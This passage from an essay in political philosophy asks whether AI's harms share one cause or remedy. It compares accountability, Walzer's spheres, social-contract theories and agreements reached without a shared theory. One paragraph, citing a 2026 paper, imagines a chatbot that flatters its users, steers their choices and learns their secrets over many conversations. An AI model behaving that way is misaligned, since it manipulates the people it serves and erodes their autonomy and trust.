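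David Mathers, another reader, objected that the size of the harms matters even if they share a source. Wind farms kill some birds, but few people conclude that they do more harm than good. If AI posed only modest dangers, its benefits might outweigh them, and targeted rules would make more sense than a halt. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, for example, does not require anyone to stop building chatbots. Futerman replied that the essay was for people who already think the risks are too high. That is a fair defence of a political alliance, but in making it he gives up the stronger claim that finding the source of the harms is enough to find the remedy.

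### Present harms that make a catastrophe more likely

The problems could also be connected without sharing a source, if each made the others worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's future itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might push them to develop or use worse weapons.

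They describe several ways in which AI without human-level abilities could be a risk factor. Software that recommends whatever holds people's attention can spread conspiracy theories about vaccines, and a population that distrusts its health officials will cope badly with an engineered virus. An AI race between states can divert money from other dangers, tempt developers to skip safety work and raise the chance of nuclear war.

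Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, combines such harms in an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and household devices are full of security holes. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments, which nobody believes, cannot organise a response. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations, and replies that today's societies are far more closely connected. This explains why a collapse might spread, but it doesn't show that people could never rebuild, and Kasirzadeh's definition of an existential catastrophe requires permanent damage.

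The evidence for the individual links varies in strength. The 2020 pandemic gave good evidence that misinformation can weaken a public health campaign, but the full sequence in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment. Still, this is enough to reject the common assumption that work on everyday harms takes attention away from catastrophe.

This does not show that the harms have a common cause. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and exposure to both is much more dangerous than the two separate risks would suggest, but they are different hazards with different remedies. Some of the seven cases also contribute very little to the risk of catastrophe. The model's error in flagging a woman in Amsterdam, for example, did not noticeably raise the chance of human extinction. Her complaint would be just as strong if the error had not raised it at all, but an official who ranked harms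 only by their contribution to catastrophe would nearly always put hers last.

### Whether "unaccountable power" is one wrong

Even if the causes differ, people might be objecting to the same thing in every case. The best candidate is unaccountable power, which is what republicans want to be free from, according to *Digital Domination*. The phrase fits the Pentagon, Amsterdam's officials and the AI companies, and it can be stretched to fit the rest.

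But the same word can refer to different complaints. Slattery and colleagues point out that in lists of AI risks, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens. "Accountable" is similarly ambiguous. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: people can see what a power does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences.

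Different parts of accountability are missing in different cases. Citizens could not see the phone-records programme. The public could see much of Amsterdam's model, but the city did not have to answer welfare recipients' objections before going ahead. AI executives give interviews about the chance of disaster, but hardly anyone can penalise them for accepting that risk. An illustrator whose customers have left knows what happened but has nobody to hold to account.

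A harder test is to imagine that all three parts are in place. Suppose a country of 12 million people has the best democracy anyone could design. The government publishes everything, courts hear every objection, all adults have an equal say, and voters can reverse any decision. The voters then make two choices about AI.

In the first case, the voters let a cheap, barely tested AI system run the dam above the valley where they all live. Each year there is a 1% chance that it fails and kills a tenth of the population, so the expected toll is 12,000 deaths a year. The system saves each of the country's four million households $30 a year, or $120 million in total. The voters are accepting one expected death for every $10,000 they save, whereas American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The decision is reckless even though everyone knew the figures, had a vote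 and runs the same risk.

The second choice concerns a public AI fund that pays out $12 billion a year. Six million adults have jobs, and another three million have lost theirs to software. The workers vote to split the money only among themselves, at $2,000 each. An equal division would have given every adult about $1,333.

A republican can fairly reply that the democracy in the fund case was less perfect than it looked. The vote fails Pettit's test because the three million can reasonably blame a hostile majority rather than bad luck. But if the voters had given the unemployed twice as much as the workers, the workers would have lost money, and few republicans would call that domination. To tell a hostile division from a generous one, the republican needs a view about fair shares, and the verdict on the vote depends mostly on that view. The reply also doesn't help with the dam, because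 nobody in that case singled anyone out.

The idea of unaccountable power could cover both choices if power counted as accountable only when it served ends that every citizen could reasonably accept. Every injustice would then count as unaccountable power, but an official who asked how safe the dam must be, or how to divide the $12 billion, would learn only that the answer has to be acceptable. The narrower sense implies clear steps, such as publishing the programme or holding a vote, but it misses some of the worst decisions.

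Saeri and colleagues found a pattern that might be the common structure instead. Their experts thought that users and the general public were most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for addressing them. People who decide how much danger to create often do not bear most of it, which gives them a reason to create too much. But the voters below the dam bear all the danger they create and are still reckless. The pattern also occurs outside AI. As Saeri and colleagues note, passengers depend on aircraft engineers in the same way, and aviation deals with this through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability.

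### What five remedies would do

Problems with different causes can have the same remedy, just as a seat belt helps whether the driver was drunk or the road was icy. These are rough judgements about five common proposals.

| Case | Disclosure | Outside checks | Redistribution | Bans | Dispersal of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Lets people contest it | Help greatly | Does nothing | Work for clearly defined uses | Does little, since the state can change supplier |
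| Welfare model | Reveals bias in the totals | Help greatly | Does little | Leave biased caseworkers in charge | Does little |
| Lost work | Does little | Do little | Restores income but not standing | Delay the loss | Helps if workers gain shares or keep some work |
| Frontier AI | Has to come first | Help greatly | Does nothing | Work if every country joins | May increase the danger |
| Gradual disempowerment | Helps people who can afford to stop | Help while governments still listen | Helps, but may free the state from taxpayers | Work if they bind all competitors | Helps |
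| Open-weight models | Helps before release | Help before release | Does nothing | Reduce misuse but protect the leader | Reduces one danger and raises another |
| AI citizens or rulers | Fails if nobody can follow the reasons | Depend on who can check | Depends on who counts as a member | Wrong nobody now, but might later | Helps against a single ruler |

Disclosure and outside checks are useful in the most cases, partly because regulators, voters and courts all need information before they can act. They are weakest where harm builds up from events that are each acceptable on their own. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that flatters its users, influences their choices and learns their secrets over many conversations. An inspector who examined any one conversation might find no broken rule. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends both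 central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear treaties, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

The survey of experts gives some idea of how much ordinary measures would help. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, with and without practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. With precautions, the average estimate for competition fell from about 17% to 7%. The estimate for the concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%, and the estimate for inequality and unemployment was also still 11%.

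The exact figures deserve little weight, because experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and the researchers left "precautions" vague enough for each expert to imagine different ones. The researchers' explanation of why some risks would remain high despite precautions is more convincing. An engineer can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon, but no safeguard inside a model determines who owns the company or who still has a job. Competition policy, labour law and taxation deal with those questions.

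The AI Now Institute's preferred remedy, organising workers, would help in several cases. A union can limit monitoring, bargain over layoffs and refuse to install a dangerous system. But its power depends on the employer needing its members, so automation weakens it. Unions also do nothing for welfare applicants, who have no labour to withhold from the city.

Dispersing power is the least reliable of the five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. People who predict that dispersal will bring safety have to explain their reasoning too. Ten small laboratories have less political influence than one large one, but they also give a reckless engineer more places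 to work.

### Which cases belong together

The Pentagon, Amsterdam and frontier AI cases form the clearest group. In each, identifiable people make a decision that binds or endangers others who have not authorised it, and publicity, independent checks and a rule made by a legitimate public body would resolve much of the complaint. Some problems would remain in each case, because voters would still have to decide which errors are fair and how much risk is reasonable, and foreigners would still have no vote. But a theory of who may hold power, and on what terms, would be useful in all three.

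Lost work and gradual disempowerment have a common cause, since both come from AI replacing people under competition that nobody controls. The wrongs are different, though, because a translator may want a share of the gains while a retired teacher wants a real vote. The two problems do not quite have a common remedy either. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the danger of relying on the state, paying the translator could leave the teacher with less influence.

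Open-weight models fall between the two groups. As in the first group, there is a clear decision-maker, the developer. But making the developer accountable would not remove the difficulty, because even a fully legitimate body would have to choose between two dangers.

The problem of AI citizens has the least in common with the others. Only 3% of the lists that Slattery and colleagues collected mention the welfare or rights of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues included the subject in their survey but left it out of their main charts, because their scale of harms did not cover harm to AI systems and their experts disagreed about whether the question meant harm to AI or to humans.

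A better questionnaire might fix that, but part of the difficulty would remain. Every other case assumes a known group of people to whom those in power should answer, even if its limits are hard to set. With AI citizens, membership of the group is in dispute. Political theorists have long called this the boundary problem. A people cannot decide by a vote who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Even if the town with 900 human voters held an open election on whether to admit its artificial resident, the resident could fairly ask why only the humans had a ballot.

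## One theory, several theories, or agreement without a theory

Utilitarianism is the clearest example of monism, the belief in one basic principle rather than the several that pluralists accept. When a clerk loses a job or a city investigates the wrong welfare applicants, a utilitarian would ask how this affects everyone's well-being. The same test applies to the town's artificial resident. If it can enjoy things or suffer, its well-being counts, and whether it should vote depends on how its vote would affect everyone's well-being. Many people who work on AI policy would rather not choose between monism and pluralism, and look for measures that people can support for different reasons.

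### Mill's umpire

In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill gave the best argument for monism. If there were several ultimate principles, the same action might be right under one and wrong under another, and people would need "some more general principle, as umpire between them". That more general principle would then be the only ultimate one. A government that has to choose between patients' privacy and a more accurate diagnostic tool seems to need such a principle.

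Pluralists can accept part of Mill's argument. If there is a right answer when privacy and health conflict, something must make it right, perhaps a general rule that saving a life outweighs a minor intrusion. But that rule still involves two values. Mill has to show that both matter only because they affect happiness, and the need for a way to settle conflicts between them doesn't show that. Some conflicts may also have no right answer, even if one would be useful.

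The best-known objection to utilitarian monism concerns slavery. Johannsen's *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* takes two versions of it from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. One critic fears that a utilitarian government might someday find that slavery maximised happiness, and introduce it. Utilitarians can answer this critic with evidence that slavery makes people miserable. Another critic doesn't expect slavery to maximise happiness but thinks that even if it did, this would not be a good reason for it, so evidence about real societies does not answer her objection.

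R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) that people acquired their moral reactions in a world where slavery is cruel, so those reactions are a poor guide to an imaginary world where it isn't. AI makes the case harder to dismiss as imaginary, because a company might one day build a sentient system that enjoys obeying, then own and sell millions of copies. Hare could say that people's reactions are least reliable in a case this new, but the reactions that make utilitarianism attractive might be just as unreliable there.

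Johannsen suggests keeping happiness as one basic principle among several. A pluralist could then say that slavery which maximised happiness would be efficient but far too unfair.

### Power-sharing liberalism

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, propose a single theory with AI in mind. They call it power-sharing liberalism, and it draws on the political philosopher Danielle Allen's book *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). They derive it in four steps:

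1. Technology should advance human flourishing.
2. People cannot flourish without autonomy. This includes negative liberties, such as privacy and free expression, and positive ones, such as a share in governing.
3. Autonomy requires democracy, because everyone lives under rules that other people help to make.
4. Autonomy also has a material basis. People need a place in the productive economy, so that they do not have to give up power in exchange for prosperity.

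This view explains a lot, including what is wrong with a comfortable tyranny and why a clerk who loses a job but receives a public dividend as large as the old salary has still lost something. Allen and colleagues also make the fair criticism that existing regulation mostly protects negative liberties and neglects people's right to take part in decisions.

They call the choice between tackling present harms and preventing extinction a false dichotomy. They see it as a problem of organisation, which governments can solve by leaving bias and privacy to existing agencies and creating a new body to track dangerous abilities. They are right that a government can do both. But suppose a developer wants to publish a powerful model's weights. An agency charged with spreading economic power might approve, while the body that tracks dangerous abilities might want to stop it. Both would be acting in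 line with power-sharing liberalism, and someone above them would still have to decide which aim comes first.

The second step is also open to dispute. A monk who has taken a vow of obedience might say that he flourishes without governing himself. Allen and colleagues could reply that the state only has to protect his chance to take part, which he is free to decline. They have less to say about an artificial person, because a theory of human flourishing doesn't cover what people would owe one.

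### What new facts can change

AI has changed many of the facts that political theorists took for granted. Whether it also changes the basic principles depends partly on an argument that Cohen published in 2003 and developed in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out its three premises:

- Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
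- The explanation involves a more basic principle, which people could still hold if the fact were false.
- This series of explanations soon ends at a principle that does not depend on any fact.

AI can give people a reason to adopt a new rule without changing the principle behind it. Suppose someone argues that police should need a warrant to search street-camera footage with AI, because software can now cheaply trace anyone's movements. That fact supports the rule only if officials should not be able to follow people's private lives at will. Someone could have held that principle in 1950, before such software existed.

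If Cohen is right, new facts need not change anyone's basic principles, but they can reveal that a principle was less basic than it seemed. "One person, one vote" looks basic as long as people can't copy themselves. An artificial citizen that could make a thousand copies of itself shows that the rule depended on this fact. The deeper principle may be that nobody should have more influence than anyone else.

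Ypi (2012) objects that the series of explanations in Cohen's argument never ends. Cohen answers that people have finite minds, so their reasons must stop somewhere. David Miller argues that some principles do depend on facts, since "respect people's will" makes sense only if people have wills. Cohen replies that the same fact would fit "frustrate people's will" equally well, so it cannot be a reason for either principle (Rossi 2015, *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*).

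Rossi objects that principles free of all facts are too general to settle particular political questions. A judge who knows only that officials should not follow people at will cannot tell whether filming someone for a week is too much. Rossi also warns that people's intuitions about basic principles may reflect the society they grew up in, which is a particular worry because every society so far has consisted only of humans. These are good reasons not to expect much practical help from Cohen's argument, but they do not refute it.

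The argument also doesn't support monism. It implies that every chain of reasons ends at a principle that doesn't depend on facts, but different chains may end at different principles. The case for the warrant may end at freedom from domination, while the case for helping a displaced cleaner may end at a duty to put the worst-off first. A utilitarian who thinks both chains end at well-being needs a separate argument for that.

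Cohen was a pluralist, and Johannsen argues that Cohen's thesis favours pluralism. If a basic principle does not depend on facts, its defenders cannot dismiss an awkward case by saying it will never happen. Someone who thought equality was the only basic principle would have to make everybody worse off in any imaginable world where that was the only way to make them equal. Johannsen expects few people to find a principle they would follow in every such case. This argument is persuasive for anyone who trusts their reactions to imaginary cases, but Hare did not trust such reactions.

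### Different principles for different settings

Rawls's theory covers more than most, but he did not expect it to cover everything. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he writes that there is "no reason to suppose ahead of time" that principles suited to a society's basic structure will hold for all cases, and that they might not suit private associations or relations between countries. This warning is sensible, but a large AI company is hard to classify because it is legally a private association whose decisions could affect people's prospects as much as a tax code does.

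In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller argues that what justice requires depends on the relationship between people. He thinks need should govern families and other close communities, desert should govern workplaces, and equality should govern relations among citizens. This matches how most people judge. They expect parents to feed their children according to need, not productivity, and companies to set salaries by the work staff do, not by how many children they have. On this view, a Meta employee whose keystrokes helped to train an AI agent might deserve part of what the agent earns. It is less clear what the company would owe a stranger whose holiday photographs were used to train the agent, because they have none of the three relationships unless they are fellow citizens.

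Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), starts instead from the goods that people distribute. Each kind of good has its own rule, which comes from what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, political office to whoever persuades the voters, and luxuries to whoever can pay. According to the encyclopedia entry *Complex Equality (Walzer)*, his central rule is that nobody should receive one good merely because they have another, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive.

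Walzer therefore worries less about someone who has a great deal of one good than about someone who can turn it into all the others. The founder of an AI company may get rich by selling a better model, but should not be able to use the money to buy legislators or jump the queue for a kidney. This captures much of what people fear about AI companies, which could turn a lead in one technology into control over the news, the economy and the army. Walzer's remedy is what he calls blocked exchanges, laws that stop people from trading goods across the boundaries, as bribery laws do.

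The theory depends on people agreeing about what each good means. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that they often don't. Americans, for example, provide some medical care according to need but also let the rich buy more. There is even less agreement about access to a leading AI model, which one person might compare to a library, another to a luxury and a third to a weapon.

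Walzer may also be less of a pluralist than he appears. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets complex equality as equal freedom from domination, which would place Walzer close to Pettit. If Knoll is right, Walzer's many principles serve a single aim.

### Conflicts between spheres

Suppose a government owns a data centre with 1,000 AI chips. Hospitals could use 800 of them to read scans, and power grid operators could use 500 to look for cyberattacks. The hospitals can use the principle of need to decide which patients to scan first, but the government cannot use it to decide how many chips the hospitals should have. The government could sell time on the chips to the highest bidder, but then access to medical care would depend on money, which Walzer wants to prevent. Computing power is particularly difficult for his theory because it is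 useful in every sphere and there is no obvious rule for distributing it.

Walzer leaves disputes about the boundaries between spheres to politics. This puts democracy above the other spheres, and citizens still need reasons to vote one way or the other.

Johannsen offers pluralists a better defence. Two principles contradict each other if one requires giving the hospitals everything they need and the other requires the same for the grid. But a basic principle may require people to pursue an aim only as far as they reasonably can, given its costs to their other aims. The two principles then favour different allocations without contradicting each other, so the government can look for a compromise, such as 600 chips for the hospitals and 400 for the grid. This answers the charge that pluralism is incoherent. However, pluralists now rely on the word "reasonably" to settle conflicts, as Mill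 relied on his umpire, and another official could just as reasonably choose 700 and 300.

A utilitarian would at least know what to measure. Suppose another 100 chips would prevent 20 deaths a year in hospitals. On the grid, they would cut the annual chance of a cyberattack causing a blackout that kills 5,000 people. If they cut it by one percentage point, they would prevent an expected 50 deaths a year, so the utilitarian would give them to the grid. If they cut it by only 0.3 points, the expected number would fall to 15, and the hospitals should get them. Nobody can estimate the risk of a cyberattack that precisely, so two utilitarians could disagree about the chips as much as two pluralists.

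### Five social contracts

Another way to find out whether one theory is enough is to test several on the same problem. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) did this with five theorists who asked what would make political power over people rightful. They compared the five on three forms of legitimacy, which concern whether a government follows proper procedures, meets moral standards and is accepted by the people it rules. They also compared them on explicit consent, tacit consent (which people give by, for example, staying in a country) and hypothetical consent. Then they asked how well governments' use and regulation of AI meet each theorist's standards, and where AI exposes gaps in the theories.

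| Theorist | What makes power rightful | Where AI causes trouble | What Chung and Schiff would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | The ruler keeps the peace | Harms can spread without any disorder | A named authority answerable for each public AI system |
| Locke | People consent, and the government protects their rights | People cannot realistically opt out | A way to reverse decisions that affect rights |
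| Rousseau | Citizens write the laws they obey | Software applies rules that citizens never saw | Citizens' assemblies and a part in design |
| Rawls | People would accept the principles under fair conditions | Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot see | Tests for unfair results |
| Nozick | The state respects property and voluntary agreements | Harms may violate nobody's rights | Real alternatives for people who refuse to use AI |

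Chung and Schiff conclude that none of the five theories is enough on its own and propose a hybrid. Their strategies include citizen juries for high-stakes systems, independent audits, and oversight that combines local, national and international bodies.

The comparison is useful, but it tests the theories by interpreting them. It uses brief examples, such as credit scoring and immigration screening, and does not follow one AI system through all five theories. Books from 1651 and 1762 unsurprisingly leave out multinational technology companies, and a gap in a book may be easy for its author's followers to fill. Chung and Schiff are also a little unfair to Nozick, who wrote at length about activities that put many people at risk without their consent. They acknowledge that they set aside feminist and postcolonial critics of the social contract, and that they treat AI only as an instrument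 of power, not as a possible party to the contract.

One of their proposals is to regularly measure whether the public believes an AI system is fair. That would detect resentment, but not unfairness that people cannot notice, such as the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model.

Most parts of the hybrid are compatible. For example, a city can name a responsible official, hold an assembly and also allow appeals. But Rawls's followers and Nozick's would still disagree about money, such as whether the state may take AI companies' shares for a public fund. The hybrid takes fairness from Rawls and resistance to coercion from Nozick, but does not determine which should prevail when they conflict.

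### Agreement without a shared reason

People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. One person wants to protect an endangered species because humans owe something to nature, another because other species depend on it, and a third because it might one day yield a medicine. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that a committee on human rights in the 1940s agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked why.

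Sunstein's agreements demand less than what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. An agreement of Sunstein's kind can cover just a single rule or verdict. Judges with little time can reach one, and the losers do not have to hear that their deepest convictions are false.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people working on AI policy use agreements that don't depend on a shared theory when action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They wanted to unite those who worry about present harms with those who worry about future catastrophes. Both groups could support limits on military AI, defences against disinformation, and more caution in publishing research that criminals might misuse. Both could also oppose tools that let a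 government control what its citizens see. The first group would object that such tools already manipulate people, and the second that a regime might use them to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas think that divided experts lose influence. A public quarrel in 2003 left policymakers with a caricature of nanotechnology. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who united against missile defences helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting them. Three selected cases cannot prove that unity gives experts influence, and the superpowers had another reason to sign the treaty, which spared them an expensive arms race. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because it thought the threat had changed.

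Stix and Maas admit that an agreement on AI could break down in the same way. Suppose a utilitarian and a republican both support a law that requires independent tests before a company releases a powerful model. The utilitarian wants fewer expected deaths, and the republican wants to stop executives from deciding at will how much danger everyone else lives with. If the tests cost $1 billion a year and found nothing serious in ten years, the utilitarian might reasonably want to repeal the law, but the republican would want to keep it. Neither would have changed their principles, because they agreed only while the facts gave both of them reason to support the law.

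Disagreement can return even sooner if the law is unclear. A judge might have to decide whether the law applies to a model that a company uses only internally. A consumer group that backed the law to protect customers would say no, and supporters who feared a catastrophe would say yes. The judge cannot appeal to the law's purpose, because its supporters did not share one. Vaguer texts are easier to agree on but hide more disagreement. Stix and Maas consider this kind of agreement the worst outcome, since a promise of "responsible AI" can end the debate without producing a policy.

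People can also agree on something unjust, as Sunstein accepts, and he thinks a deeper theory is sometimes necessary to expose the injustice. Tennessee's legislators voted by large majorities to deny AI systems legal personhood, and they did not need a shared theory of what a person is to do so. If an artificial person ever existed, the size of those majorities would give it no reason to accept the result.

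### Agreement on a direction

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn look for agreement on the direction in which AI should move people's views about policy, which is weaker than agreement on a policy. They call this a vector field approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at every point. Each point is a set of values, and its arrow shows how AI changes the best policy according to those values. If nearly all the arrows point the same way, an adviser can recommend that direction without deciding whose values are right.

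Sharing the gains from AI is a good example. Someone who gives away 1% of a $50,000 income gives $500. If AI raised that income to $50 million, the same person could give $500,000 without becoming any more generous. Both selfish and generous people therefore have reason to support wider sharing than before, because they would give up much less of what they care about.

However, people can agree on the direction and still want opposite things. Suppose a libertarian used to think that a country should spend 0.1% of its budget on AI safety and now thinks 0.5%, while a social democrat has moved from 2% to 5%. Both favour more spending than they did before, but if the country now spends 1%, the libertarian wants to halve the spending and the social democrat wants to multiply it by five. They would agree on an increase only if the country spent less than 0.5%. The approach is therefore most useful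 where governments have done almost nothing, as with some of AI's newer dangers.

On other questions, AI leads people with different concerns to different conclusions. It gives a liberal who fears tyranny more reason to limit the state's power, and gives someone who fears homemade biological weapons more reason to expand it. The approach also starts from whatever values people already hold, so cheap surveillance gives a dictator who values only staying in office a reason to do more of it.

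### A constitutional moment

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for the right theory, because people make the norms they live by rather than discover them. On this view, AI has created a constitutional moment, a time when a society has to renegotiate its basic norms as well as pass new laws. AI affects work, schools, medicine and war at once. It can spread quickly because people don't need to build new factories to start using it. Ordinary people also have power because governments and employers need them, and AI may weaken that power.

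Defenders of this view still accept limits on which norms people can adopt. Existing norms limit how people may change them, and new ones can fail if they do not let people with different values live well together. Even if there were moral truths, people who had not reached them through their own reflection would experience them as an imposition. A government should therefore not ask an AI system to find the correct theory and then enforce the answer, though it might use AI to help citizens think, as a good teacher does. The view's main attraction is that it gives people a reason to want a say in the rules even if somebody else could write better ones.

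But deliberation needs rules about who takes part and whose views count, and people cannot settle these by deliberating without rules. Defenders could appeal to existing norms, but AI has put those norms in doubt. Cohen made a similar point against Rawls. As Bertram explains, Rawls's procedure for choosing principles treats people as free and equal, so it relies on a principle that it did not produce. Similarly, anyone who wants citizens to settle AI's place in society together already believes that citizens are entitled to take part in the decision.

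Some participants also have far more power than others. OpenAI has set up a team to ask how free societies should change to accommodate AI. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, lists principles to guide the team's work and admits that they are in tension. For example, people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, but someone must be able to trace an AI system's actions to a responsible person or organisation when it puts bystanders or their property at serious risk. Ball accepts that no single company can answer such questions. Still, a company that drafts the first proposals can influence which answers others consider.

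Deliberation is also slow. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met for nearly four months, longer than the open model Kimi took to match a leading closed one, and the states then took most of another year to ratify it. The delegates disagreed deeply about slavery. They wrote a text that protected it without using the word, so that both its opponents and its defenders could sign. The agreement held for about seventy years before it collapsed into civil war, and the enslaved people it harmed in the meantime had no seat at the convention.
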